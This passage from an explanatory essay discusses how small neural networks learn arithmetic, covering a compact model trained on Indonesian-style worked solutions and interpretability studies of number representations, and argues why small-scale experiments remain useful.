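Size may not be the most important difference. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) describes a model with 86 million parameters, trained on worked solutions based on an Indonesian teaching method that works through arithmetic from left to right. The model solved over 80% of unseen problems and was competitive with much larger language models. Extrapolating from the accuracy and size of the larger models would have underestimated this one, because size doesn't account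 for differences in training data.

### The case for small networks

Small experiments are still useful. Researchers know every example a small network was trained on, so they can be certain that a test sum is new. They can also change one thing and keep everything else fixed, which is almost impossible with a commercial language model whose training data are secret. Finally, they can repeat the training with many different random seeds. Three hundred runs without a success are enough to put a recipe's success rate below 1%, but that many runs would be infeasible for a model that takes months to train.

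Small networks are also easier to inspect. Nanda and colleagues could check their account of a one-layer network by removing each frequency and measuring how much performance fell. Kantamneni and Tegmark used that account to look for the same method in models with billions of parameters. They found numbers arranged on circles, but also along a line, which the small network had not required. The small experiment gave them a pattern to look for, though the large models might not have used anything like it.

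Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model first learned to follow the written steps and only later began to retrieve intermediate results without working them out. If larger models learn in the same order, blocking their access to the written steps should do great damage early in training and less later. Developers who save checkpoints during training could test this prediction on a large model in the same way. A negative result would show that the order depends on the small model's size or on its unusual training data.
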